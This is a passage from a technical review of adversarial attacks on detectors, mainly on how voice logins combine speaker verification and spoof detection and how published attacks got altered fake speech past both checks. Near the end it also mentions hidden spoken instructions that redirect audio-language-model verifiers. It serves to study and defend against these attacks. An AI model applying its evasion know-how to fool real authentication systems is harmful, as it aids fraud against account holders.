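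He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, a defence meant to make changes that evade one check fail another. It compares the classifier's answers on the original image and on two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels; the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few. The attack succeeded on every image. For digits, defeating the combination required 23% more change than defeating the colour reduction alone. For photographs it required less (0.60 against 0.95), probably because these figures are the smallest changes that a search found, which may not be the smallest that exist.

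Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a reason for these failures. Consider a classifier that can also reject images, and call it robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half that distance:

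1. Take an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the system accepts it, use the system's label.
2. If the system rejects it, search every image within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system accepts it. The image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the system must label it correctly. The construction also works in reverse. So, in principle, the option to reject altered images only doubles the change a system can withstand.

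This can be used to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. The claimed results for one published detector were equivalent to at least 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% against changes half that size. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had claims that implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks. Where robustness was mathematically proven, the two approaches matched closely, with 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier against changes half the size.

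The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Step 2 would take impractically long for a neural network, so a good detector might exist even if no equally good classifier is fast enough to use. Tramèr considers this unlikely with current methods, since a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The proof also requires a true measure of distance between inputs. The usual measure of size for one common attack, which places a conspicuous patch on part of an image, does not meet this requirement.

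Newer detectors have continued to fail. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested several that measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. None withstood an attacker who knew the detector and could calculate its gradients. An attack using a single objective that covered two layers of the network evaded every detector that fits a statistical distribution to the training data. An attack on one of these detectors also defeated a closely related one it had not targeted. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that defences for language models have repeatedly broken in the same way once attackers optimised against them.

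### White-box access, black-box access and transfer

Most of these attacks depended on white-box access, which lets the attacker calculate gradients directly. Companies usually keep their detectors private, so an outside attacker has black-box access at most. The attacker can instead build or obtain substitute detectors, optimise an input against them with full access, and rely on the same input passing the real ones.

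Carlini and Wagner tested whether an attack on one defended classifier would also work on another. They split the training data in half, trained a defended classifier on each half, and used the first to attack the second. The altered digits fooled the second classifier 98% of the time, with only 4% more change than an undefended classifier required under the same conditions. The attacker in this test knew the type of defence and had similar data, which is less likely in an attack on a commercial system.

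Transfer between different kinds of detector is less reliable and often works better in one direction than the other. He et al. altered photographs to fool each of their three detectors, then tested them on the other two. The table gives the share that passed.

| Optimised against | Passed the detector that reads the image | Passed the detector that reads inner layers | Passed the detector that reads the final hidden layer |
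|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Almost every input passed the third detector, but inputs made to fool it rarely passed the others. Its high miss rates are better evidence of its own weakness than of a flaw it shares with the others. Carlini and Wagner had found that, on photographs, it usually scored an altered image as more natural than the original.

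*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes optimised against one of seven detectors of AI-generated images also fooled the others. It measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Three of the detectors used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Changes optimised against one of these three reduced the AUROC of the other two by 78% to 95%, but reduced that of two detectors with a different architecture by at most 5.5%.

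An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can optimise an input against several substitute detectors at once. Eddoubi and colleagues minimised the average success of six detectors and tested the resulting images on the seventh, whose AUROC fell by between 55% and 98%. Random noise of comparable size had much less effect. For the two detectors that had resisted the CLIP-based attacks, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26. However, each had a close relative among the six substitutes, and attacking that relative alone reduced the target's AUROC even more. The main advantage of using several substitutes is that the attacker does not need to know which one resembles the target.

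Five detectors from outside the group are a harder test of the attack. Three lost only 20% to 25% of their AUROC, while the other two lost 63% and 81%. These figures may overstate the danger, because Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well as the fakes, and an attacker has no reason to make real images look fake. They also measured each detector separately, so the results do not show how often one image would pass several unfamiliar detectors in a row.

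Transfer also depends on how the input reaches the system. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that subtly altered audio often fails as an attack when it is played through a loudspeaker.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker without good substitutes for the detectors has to learn from the system's responses, and the number of tries needed depends on how much information those responses contain. Suppose a pipeline has three independent stages, each of which passes one candidate in 1,000. If the system reports only an overall refusal and the attacker tries candidates blindly, a success takes about 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 10⁹, tries.

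If the system reveals which stages refused an input, and the attacker can combine partial solutions, passing all three stages takes about 3,000 tries. About 1,000 tries produce a candidate that passes the first stage. The attacker keeps the feature responsible and varies something else until the second stage accepts, then does the same for the third. A fourth stage of the same strength would add only about 1,000 tries to this search, whereas it would multiply the number of tries in a blind search by 1,000.

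Simon (1962) made the same point about complex systems in general in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. The other makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one. An interruption loses him only the current unit. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

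Both savings depend on later changes not undoing earlier progress. For the pipeline, let q be the chance that the input still passes any given earlier stage after a new change. The second stage then takes 1,000/q tries, and the third takes 1,000/q² because the input must still pass both earlier stages.

| Chance of preserving each earlier success (q) | Expected tries for three stages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 |
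| 50% | 7,000 |
| 10% | 111,000 |
| 0.1% | about 10⁹ |

If a change preserves an earlier success only 0.1% of the time, that is no more often than a fresh candidate would pass the same stage, so knowing which stage refused the input barely helps the attacker. The conflict between stages that lengthens the distance in the geometric example therefore also increases the number of attempts the search needs. If the stages do not conflict, even a 50% chance of spoiling each earlier success barely slows the attacker.

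An attacker learns more from numerical scores than from refusals, because scores show whether a rejected input came closer to acceptance. The attacker can then improve a candidate gradually instead of waiting for one in 1,000 to pass. If the system hides its scores and which stage refused an input, the attacker loses this information but can still search on substitute detectors and send the real system only the finished input.

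## How a voice login combines speaker verification with spoof detection

In a voice login, every stage checks the same few seconds of speech, so an attacker needs a single recording that passes them all. The usual measure of such systems assumes that the stages are independent, which is more accurate for ordinary fakes than for recordings optimised against the whole login.

### One login attempt

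The customer enrols by recording some speech. A neural network reduces the recording to a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The network in *ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) produces a list of 192 numbers. Developers train such networks on speech from many people, so that two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people do not.

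Later, a caller claims to be that customer and speaks. The speaker verifier makes a voiceprint of the new recording and compares it with the stored one, often by measuring the angle between the two voiceprints, treated as vectors. The spoof detector examines only the new recording.

Some services also choose a phrase at login and use speech recognition to check that the caller said it. This blocks old recordings of the customer saying something else, but not a speech synthesiser that can say any requested phrase in the customer's voice quickly enough.

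| Stage | What it reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | The words in the new recording | Whether the caller said the requested phrase |
| Spoof detector | The sound of the new recording | Whether the speech comes from a live human |
| Speaker verifier | The new recording and the stored voiceprint | Whether both voices belong to the same person |

A verifier alone accepts good synthetic speech because a cloned voice reproduces the characteristics a voiceprint records. Ge, Tak and colleagues (2022) explain in *On The Potential of Jointly-Optimised Solutions to Spoofing Attack Detection* that verifiers are trained only on genuine speech. The network therefore never has to learn to tell a person from a good copy. A verifier may still reject poor copies. In *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kanervisto, Hautamäki and colleagues (2022) mention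 one attack method that could fool a spoof detector but may be easy for a verifier to catch.

The bank also has no control over the caller's microphone. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *t-EER* that callers use their own devices, so an attacker can insert audio directly into the call. The attacker then doesn't need to play it through a loudspeaker, which often ruins subtly altered audio.

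### What the t-DCF calculates

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), in the 2020 version by Kinnunen and colleagues, estimates the average cost of errors per login attempt. It covers the spoof detector and the verifier but not the phrase check. There are three kinds of attempt: a customer using their own account, a casual impostor speaking normally, and a fake that imitates the customer. Each kind has a prior, the share of attempts the bank expects to be of that kind, and a cost for each wrong decision. The t-DCF multiplies the prior, the cost and the error rate for each kind, then adds the three products.

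Either stage of the login can turn a customer away, but a fake must pass both to get in. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) therefore uses the product rule to calculate how often fakes get through the whole login, multiplying the spoof detector's miss rate by the speaker verifier's miss rate on fakes.

In Kinnunen and colleagues' bank example, rejecting a customer carries a penalty of 1, and accepting an impostor or a fake carries a penalty of 10. Fakes make up 5% of attempts, and customers make up 99% of the rest. Suppose the spoof detector rejects 2% of genuine speech and misses 5% of fakes, while the verifier rejects 1% of customers and accepts 1% of casual impostors and 60% of fakes.

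| Kind of attempt | Prior | Cost of an error | Error rate of the whole login | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.9405 | 1 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298 | 0.0280 |
| Casual impostor | 0.0095 | 10 | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 | 0.0009 |
| Fake | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | 0.0150 |

The total is 0.044, compared with 0.310 for the verifier alone. Researchers usually divide the total by the cost of accepting everyone or the cost of rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. Here the cost of accepting everyone is lower, at 0.595, so the normalised cost is 0.074. A value of 1 would mean the system was no better than having no checks.

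The spoof detector also rejects some genuine customers, so with these error rates it reduces the total cost only if more than about one attempt in 290 is a fake.

The example also shows how much the independence assumption matters. If the verifier accepted every fake that the spoof detector missed, 5% of fakes would get in instead of 3%, and the total cost would rise to 0.054 even though neither stage's error rate had changed. An attacker who optimises recordings can do far more damage by raising those error rates. If half of the attacker's recordings passed both stages, the total cost would be 0.279, almost as high as with the verifier alone against ordinary fakes.

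### Five reasons for assuming independence

Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem "somewhat questionable" but give five reasons for it. All five are more convincing for ordinary fakes than for a recording optimised against both stages.

The two stages perform different tasks, so they provide complementary information about a recording. But passing one stage need not make it harder to pass the other. The customer's real speech passes both, and an attacker may be able to improve one score without harming the other. The tasks also overlap, because a verifier rejects some poor fakes, and Ge and colleagues describe the influences of the two stages as "not independent". Some spoof detectors also use the speaker's identity. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) compares a detector that suppresses this information with one that uses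 it to catch fakes that do not quite match the speaker.

The verifier in the 2020 tests was trained on 7,325 speakers, none of whom should appear in the spoof detector's training data. This prevents the two stages from memorising the same voices, but an attacker only needs to find out how each score responds when the recording changes.

The verifier's score depends on which customer the caller claims to be, while the spoof detector applies the same model to everyone. Across many customers, this difference could weaken the correlation between the two scores. But an attacker usually targets one customer, whose stored voiceprint stays fixed, so both scores then vary only with the recording. The shared spoof model may even help the attacker, since a change to the recording that gets past it for one customer might also work for others.

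Separate companies may build the two stages using different methods, software and data. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment also worked separately, but their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. Using two suppliers may make it harder for an outsider to obtain substitutes for both stages, but it does not protect against someone who already has them.

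The two stages typically analyse different features of the sound and use different classifiers. This helps against an attacker who can optimise against only one stage, because audio altered to fool one detector often fails to fool a dissimilar one. An attacker who optimises against both stages does not need the alterations to transfer. Some newer designs give up the difference in features. For example, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses one encoder, the network that turns sound into numbers, for both tasks.

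Kinnunen and colleagues concede that the two stages may still be somewhat dependent when both process the same recordings. They ignore this mainly so that different parties can measure the two error rates separately, even on different data. This suited ASVspoof, a series of public contests in detecting fake speech, because the organisers could supply a verifier and its error rates while contestants worked only on spoof detectors. Measuring the dependence would require both stages' scores for every recording.

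Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues later measured the correlation between the two stages' scores for five verifiers and three spoof detectors. On fakes, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.37. The correlation was positive for all five verifiers with AASIST, a widely used detector, so fakes that sounded more like the customer also tended to seem more genuine. It was negative for all five with the other two detectors.

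For one pair that included AASIST, the researchers also calculated the correlation separately for each of 13 attack methods. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 and averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 when all the fakes were pooled. Part of the pooled correlation probably arises because some attack methods are harder than others for both stages, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. These correlations are between the stages' scores, so they do not give a phi for the stages' misses, which depend on accept-or-reject decisions. The researchers kept the independence assumption because their combined results were consistent with those of the individual stages. They tested only ordinary fakes, so the correlations could be very different for optimised recordings.

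The same experiments showed that the spoof detector that works best alone does not always work best with a verifier. The measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. AASIST alone had a lower rate than another detector (0.65% against 1.08%), but when each was paired with the most accurate verifier, the pair with AASIST had the higher combined rate (1.18% against 0.95%).

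### Measuring the combined system directly

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a cost function that does not need the independence assumption. It keeps the three kinds of attempt, the priors and the costs, but requires the whole system to give each attempt a single score. The evaluator sets one threshold and counts the errors:

a-DCF = (prior × cost × share rejected) for customers + (prior × cost × share accepted) for casual impostors + (prior × cost × share accepted) for fakes

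The last term now contains the measured share of fakes that got through, so it accounts for any correlation between the stages. The system does not need two separate scores, or even two stages. A veto pipeline can produce a single score by using the verifier's score when the spoof detector accepts a recording and minus infinity otherwise.

The disadvantage is that someone must run the complete system on the same recordings. The result also still depends on the chosen priors, costs and attacks, and published figures often use the threshold that works best on the test data, whereas a bank has to choose its threshold in advance. Kinnunen and colleagues measured the difference using the t-DCF. One leading ASVspoof 2019 entry had a normalised cost of 0.037 when they set the spoof detector's threshold on the test data, but 0.326 when they set it on separate development data. They suggest that the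 variety of attacks may explain the gap.

### Fused and jointly trained systems

Once an evaluator can score the whole system, its designers no longer need to let each stage reject a recording on its own. They can instead use score fusion, which combines the two stages' scores into one number. The simplest way is to average them, but then a very high score from one stage can compensate for a low score from the other. For example, if the verifier gives a recording +10 and the spoof detector gives it −2, the average is +4, which passes a threshold of zero. An attacker could exploit this by improving whichever score is easier to raise.

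Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, compared averaging with a non-linear formula:

combined score = −log[(1 − ρ)e^(−v) + ρe^(−s)]

Here v is the verifier's score, s is the spoof detector's, and ρ sets the weight of fakes relative to casual impostors. The lower score dominates, much as in a veto pipeline. With ρ = 0.5, the recording in the example gets −1.3 and fails. In their development tests, replacing the linear formula with this one reduced the normalised a-DCF from 0.721 to 0.366.

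Embedding fusion combines the stages earlier. Another network takes the voiceprints and a similar list of numbers from the spoof detector and turns them into one score. This network can use details that would be lost in separate scores, but combining the stages makes it harder to tell which one caused an error. Asali and colleagues use a related design that multiplies the voiceprint by the spoof detector's score, which shrinks the voiceprint towards zero when a recording seems fake. Their best version had an a-DCF of 0.030 on ASVspoof 2019 data.

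Joint training adjusts both stages towards a shared goal, so the spoof detector can focus on fakes that the verifier would accept. Kanervisto and colleagues trained two stages directly to reduce the t-DCF and improved it by 20%. In Ge and colleagues' work, joint training reduced the equal error rate on fakes from 1.12% to 0.75% but raised it on casual impostors from 1.38% to 2.44%. They suspected the cause was too few speakers in the training data, which had only 20.

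Kurnaz and colleagues found the same trade-off on the much larger ASVspoof 5 dataset. They kept the networks that analyse the sound fixed and trained the parts that produce and combine the scores. Compared with non-linear score fusion alone, this reduced the a-DCF from 0.251 to 0.196 and the equal error rate on fakes from 11.9% to 7.6%, but the equal error rate on casual impostors rose from 4.2% to 8.0%. They attribute the increase to their training objective, which gave accepted fakes twice the weight of accepted impostors. With a threshold chosen in advance, the jointly trained system's a-DCF was 0.210, still better than score fusion.

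Results from 2026 show that these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar recordings. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system entered in the WildSpoof contest. Its a-DCF was 0.052 on one evaluation set but 0.216 on the final one. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry, a cascade of a spoof detector and several verifiers, which had an average a-DCF of 0.202. The two results may not cover exactly the same recordings, but they show no large advantage for joint training. The cascade's spoof detector had an equal error rate of only 0.16% on familiar data but generalised poorly to unfamiliar datasets such as ASVspoof 5.

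### Whether the tests include adversarial recordings

Most of these evaluations used only ordinary fakes. The studies by Ge, Kanervisto, Shim, Asali and their colleagues all used data from the ASVspoof 2019 contest, which include synthesised, converted and replayed speech but no recordings altered specifically to mislead a detector. Their results therefore do not show how the systems would perform against an adaptive attacker.

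ASVspoof 5 was the first contest in the series to include adversarial attacks, as Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5*. According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), the organisers put them only in the final evaluation set, which contestants had not seen. Seven of the 16 attack types in that set are adversarial, so the final results of Kurnaz and colleagues on that dataset include adversarial recordings. But the headline figures pool all 16 types, so strong results on ordinary fakes could hide weak results on adversarial ones.

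The ASVspoof 5 attackers also tested their attacks on substitute detectors rather than on the contestants' systems, so the contest measures how well prepared attacks transfer to a login system the attackers have not tested against.

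## Altered speech that passes both voice checks

A fake that fools the spoof detector is useless to a fraudster if it no longer sounds like the customer. Researchers tested the first attacks on spoof detectors against the detector alone, so they did not account for this problem. Later studies added a speaker verifier and measured how many altered recordings passed both.

### From one check to two

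In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) built three spoof detectors similar to strong entries in the ASVspoof 2019 contest. With white-box access, they made small changes to the recordings that raised the detectors' equal error rates from 4–6% to 87–93%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detectors were usually scoring spoofed speech as more genuine than real speech. Five listeners could not tell the altered recordings from the originals. Changes optimised against one detector also made the others less accurate, especially those with a similar design.

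Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, objected that this work left out the verifier and trained every detector on the same data. They also argued that converting a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's frequencies over time) back into audio tends to erase changes made to it. When they repeated this type of attack with separate training data, the highest acceptance rate at an unseen detector was 10.5%, compared with 8.1% for unaltered fakes. They suspected that earlier studies had fed altered spectrograms straight into the detectors. Liu and colleagues state that they rebuilt the audio first, so the shared training data may better explain their success.

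Kassis and Hengartner then altered the audio directly to attack a verifier and a spoof detector together. They had no access to the target systems, so they optimised 20,000 fakes against substitutes trained on other speakers, hoping the fakes would also fool the targets. On its own, the target verifier accepted 72% of the unaltered fakes. The table shows the share that passed both stages, using the best result for each method.

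| Spoof detector in the target pair | Unaltered fakes | Optimised against a substitute spoof detector | Optimised against a substitute verifier | Optimised against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lcnnFull | 1.5% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| lcnnHalf | 3.9% | 52.2% | 36.1% | 73.5% |
| SENet | 3.6% | 66.6% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The highest figure, 93.57%, came from optimising against the substitute verifier alone. Kassis and Hengartner suggest that a fake differs from the customer's real voice partly because synthesis leaves flaws, so improving the voice match also removes evidence of synthesis. The same method worked much less well against lcnnFull. Optimising against a spoof detector alone can erase the customer's voiceprint, because nothing in that objective preserves it. Optimising against both stages worked best on two of the three pairs.

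These are the best results from several substitutes and several sizes of change, and a real attacker would not know which combination to choose. Against lcnnFull, the joint attack's success ranged from 3.1% to 34.1% and was lowest with the largest changes. The substitute verifier was also the same general type as the target, which probably helped the changes transfer.

### Cues that spoof detectors share

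Two years later, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner tried to avoid relying on transfer between spoof detectors. In their tests, changes optimised against a substitute detector barely affected the four detectors that coped best with noise, which still accepted fewer than 4% of fakes. An attacker also can't adjust a recording by trial and error if the bank locks the account after a few failures.

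One attack is based on the assumption that all spoof detectors rely on a few general differences between human and machine speech. It applies a fixed series of signal-processing changes that imitate incidental features of a real recording and suppress traces of the synthesiser. A final step optimises the audio against a substitute verifier to bring the voice closer to the customer's. The attacker needs recordings of the customer but no prior contact with the target system.

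Kassis and Hengartner tested the attack on 474 fake recordings that they had selected by ear for quality from the ASVspoof 2019 data. The recordings imitated 48 people and came from 13 synthesis methods. The researchers ran them through 14 spoof detectors and five speaker verifiers, and checked a small sample with two commercial speech recognisers. The detectors accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the unaltered fakes and between 11.6% and 65.8% of the altered ones. The four detectors that had resisted transferred attacks accepted between 12% and 25% of the altered fakes.

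This is good evidence that the detectors share cues an attacker can forge. It is weaker evidence that all spoof detectors must share them, because all 14 learned from the same ASVspoof 2019 training recordings and may have picked up accidental features of that collection. The range of results also shows that some detectors depended on these cues much more than others.

The most resistant detector, WAV2VEC, uses a network pretrained on a large amount of ordinary speech, and its developers trained it with added noise. It accepted 11.6% of the altered fakes, up from 1.9%. When Kassis and Hengartner sent the recordings over a telephone network, WAV2VEC accepted 6.0%, while the seven other detectors that worked acceptably on phone audio accepted between 22% and 57%.

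The changes had mixed effects on the five verifiers. Two had the same basic design as the substitute, and their acceptance rates rose from 66% to 94% and from 60% to 82%. A third accepted nearly every fake with or without the changes. For the remaining two, the changes slightly weakened the voice match, and acceptance fell from 86% to 75% and from 69% to 65%.

The last of these was Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service for call centres. It had no spoof detector at the time, so the researchers paired its decisions with those of the 14 research detectors, none of which was a commercial product. The Voice ID results therefore describe combinations that the researchers assembled themselves. Amazon added a spoof detector after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test it.

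### How six attempts become 99%

The study's most striking result is for the spoof detector MCG and a verifier called ASVTarget1. None of the unaltered fakes passed both, but the researchers put the altered fakes' chance of success within six attempts at 99.01%. They calculated this figure from single attempts:

success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.86p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of altered recordings that pass both the spoof detector and the verifier, and 0.86 is the average pass rate at the two speech recognisers, which check the requested phrase. Working backwards from 99.01% gives a p of about 62% and a success rate of about 54% per attempt. The 93.57% reported in 2021 was for a single attempt, so it is not comparable with the 99.01%.

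The formula makes two independence assumptions. One is that passing the phrase check is unrelated to passing the other stages. The researchers tested only 25 recordings on the speech recognisers, too few to measure any relationship. If 0.86 is right, though, this assumption hardly matters, because the six-attempt figure would be between 98.1% and 99.7% however much the stages overlap.

The other assumption, that each attempt is independent of the last, matters much more. If the attack always works on 54% of customers and never on the rest, six attempts succeed 54% of the time, the same as one attempt. If it works 90% of the time on half the customers and 18% of the time on the other half, six attempts succeed about 85% of the time. Any variation between customers lowers the success rate after six attempts, for the same reason that uneven difficulty raises the joint miss rate in Eckhardt and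 Lee's model.

Kassis and Hengartner defend the assumption on the grounds that an attacker can use many synthesis methods and train them on different recordings of the customer. That is reasonable if the attacker changes method between attempts. Resubmitting the same recording would probably produce the same refusal, and a voice that is hard to clone with one method may be hard to clone with all of them. A direct test would try six different fakes on each customer's account and count the accounts where at least one is accepted.

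The same formula gives the joint acceptance rate for any pair in the study. The table compares the rates for five pairs with those given by the product rule. The phrase check affects only the last column.

| Spoof detector and verifier | Pass the detector | Pass the verifier | Product rule | Pass both | Phi | Success within six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG, ASVTarget1 | 65.8% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 62.4% | 0.03 | 99.0% |
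| SSNet, Voice ID | 61.8% | 65.3% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 0.29 | 95.5% |
| AASIST, Voice ID | 24.9% | 65.3% | 16.3% | 13.1% | −0.15 | 51.3% |
| WAV2VEC, Voice ID | 11.6% | 65.3% | 7.6% | 3.4% | −0.27 | 16.5% |
| LCNN, Voice ID | 17.9% | 65.3% | 11.7% | 1.9% | −0.54 | 9.6% |

For MCG and ASVTarget1, the product rule is almost exactly right. The attack succeeded because it raised both miss rates, from 1.9% to 65.8% at the detector and from 66.2% to 94.3% at the verifier, and it did not need the two stages to miss the same samples more often than chance. An operator who used the t-DCF with error rates from ordinary fakes would badly underestimate the risk because those rates are too low for this attack, but multiplying them would add little error.

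LCNN and Voice ID show the opposite pattern. LCNN accepted about 85 of the 474 altered recordings, and Voice ID accepted only about nine of those. If the two systems' decisions were independent, Voice ID would have accepted 55 or 56. Attacks on this pair succeeded 9.55% of the time within six attempts, the lowest rate for any pair. In their text, the researchers name RawDARTS with Voice ID as the strongest pair, at 15.55%, but three pairs in their results had lower rates. LCNN was far from the best detector on its own, so ranking detectors by their individual miss rates would not have identified this pair.

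The study does not explain why these two stages disagreed so often. Perhaps the synthesis methods that got past LCNN were poor at copying voices. In that case, an attacker who combined a better voice clone with the same alterations might get past both stages.

### Matching the voice while hiding the fake

Other studies varied the strength or aim of an alteration to see when the two requirements conflict. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) used a filter, which changes the tone and echo of a recording much as a room does. They optimised one filter for each synthesis method, and it then worked on any speaker and phrase. A longer filter gives the attacker more control over the sound but distorts it more. The longest filters added audible reverberation and weakened the voice match so much that the verifier rejected the fakes.

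Panariello and colleagues tested filters of moderate length on three spoof detectors, alone and combined with a verifier. One detector, SSL, was built on the same kind of pretrained speech network as WAV2VEC. The table gives equal error rates for attacks with white-box access to the detector.

| Spoof detector | Alone, no filter | Alone, with filter | With verifier, no filter | With verifier and filter |
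|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 21.5% | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| SSL | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The filter weakened the SSL detector on its own but hardly affected the combined system. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling this detector required so much distortion that the verifier rejected the result. If so, passing one check made the other harder to pass, which is what a designer would want. A lighter alteration was enough to fool AASIST, and the verifier gave no such protection. The combined figures also include casual impostors, whom the filter doesn't help, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for the detectors alone.

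Equal error rates also understate the effect of such an attack on a working service, because they are calculated with a threshold that is reset after the attack. If the operator kept the old, more lenient threshold, the detector would miss more of the altered fakes than the rates in the table indicate.

Filters optimised against one detector often failed against another. Those optimised against AASIST raised RawNet2's equal error rate to as much as 23.9%, but SSL's to no more than 3.6%. Filters optimised against SSL made fakes easier for AASIST to catch.

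In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) instead optimised a more flexible filter to improve the voice match. The filter made three modern verifiers more likely to accept fakes, including one not used to design it. But AASIST detected the altered fakes more easily than the unaltered ones for 11 of the 13 synthesis methods, and only slightly less easily for the other two. Estimated speech quality fell from mostly 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale.

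This seems to contradict the 2021 finding that optimising for the voice match also helps fakes get past the spoof detector. The earlier attack kept its changes within a tight limit, which may explain the difference, since a small correction can remove signs of synthesis but a large one leaves new signs. The studies also used different detectors. Todisco and colleagues warn that their clean studio recordings may have made detection easier, because the filter's effects resemble the background noise of an ordinary call.

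People also noticed that altered fakes sounded less like the real speaker. In a listening test for the 2023 study of 14 detectors, 20 participants compared pairs of recordings. They judged the speakers to be different in 18% of pairs that contained two genuine recordings of one person, 30% of pairs with an unaltered fake and 50% of pairs with an altered fake. Kassis and Hengartner describe 50% as no better than guessing, but it is clearly higher than the rate for unaltered fakes, and the audible difference might help a bank employee reviewing a disputed payment.

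### Attacks without a separate alteration

Newer attacks generate hard-to-detect speech from the start, which may weaken the conflict between the two checks. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) retrained the part of a speech synthesiser that produces the final sound, rewarding it when a spoof detector accepted the result. The table gives the detectors' equal error rates.

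| Synthesiser | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

Training against RawNet2 harmed TSSD almost as much, and it badly harmed AASIST, which was never a target. This supports the idea of shared cues, but again, all three detectors were trained on one dataset, whose fakes came from the original version of this synthesiser. The retrained synthesiser's output was also closer to real speech by an automatic measure. An attack that makes speech more natural should be less likely to damage the voice match than one that distorts a finished recording, but Cui and colleagues did not test a verifier.

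*FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to vary what a speech synthesiser said and how it spoke, guided by the detector's scores. The synthesiser and its recordings were not modified. This raised one detector's miss rate from 0% to 39.7%. Another detector missed 74% of the fakes found this way, even though its training data included speech from the same synthesiser. Fakes found using one detector also fooled others. Retraining on the fakes improved the detectors' robustness by up to 41%, so the weakness was at least partly a gap in the training data.

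An attacker trying to log in to a bank must match the customer's voice and say a random phrase, so they would have much less freedom than the language model had in this search. The result is more worrying where a detector works alone, such as in screening online audio for fakes.

Attacks on verifiers have improved too. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) impersonated enrolled speakers without any recording of them, using only the verifier's similarity scores. They succeeded up to 91.65% of the time with 50 queries, whereas an earlier attack of this kind needed at least 10,000. A limit of six attempts would stop this attack if every query counted as a login attempt. But some services send the score to the caller's device even when the screen shows only a refusal, and a verifier that runs on the attacker's own phone can't enforce a limit. The attack produces synthetic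 speech, so a spoof detector might still catch it.

Loudspeaker playback is also less of an obstacle to altered audio than it was. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of playback while optimising their recordings, which raised the success rate against verifiers by an average of 17.8 percentage points. At least 33.5% of their attacks still worked after playback. Their best detector of such recordings had an equal error rate of 11.2%.

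Some new verifiers combine an audio encoder with a language model and can judge the speaker and the phrase together. Kamel and colleagues warn that spoken instructions hidden in a recording might redirect such a model's reasoning. If that worked, an attacker could exploit a single flaw to pass two checks that used to be separate.

### Which detectors held up

Detectors built on pretrained speech networks resisted attacks best in both of the 2023 studies, but their advantage was limited. Altered fakes still had estimated six-attempt success rates of 16% to 43% against WAV2VEC paired with each of the five verifiers.

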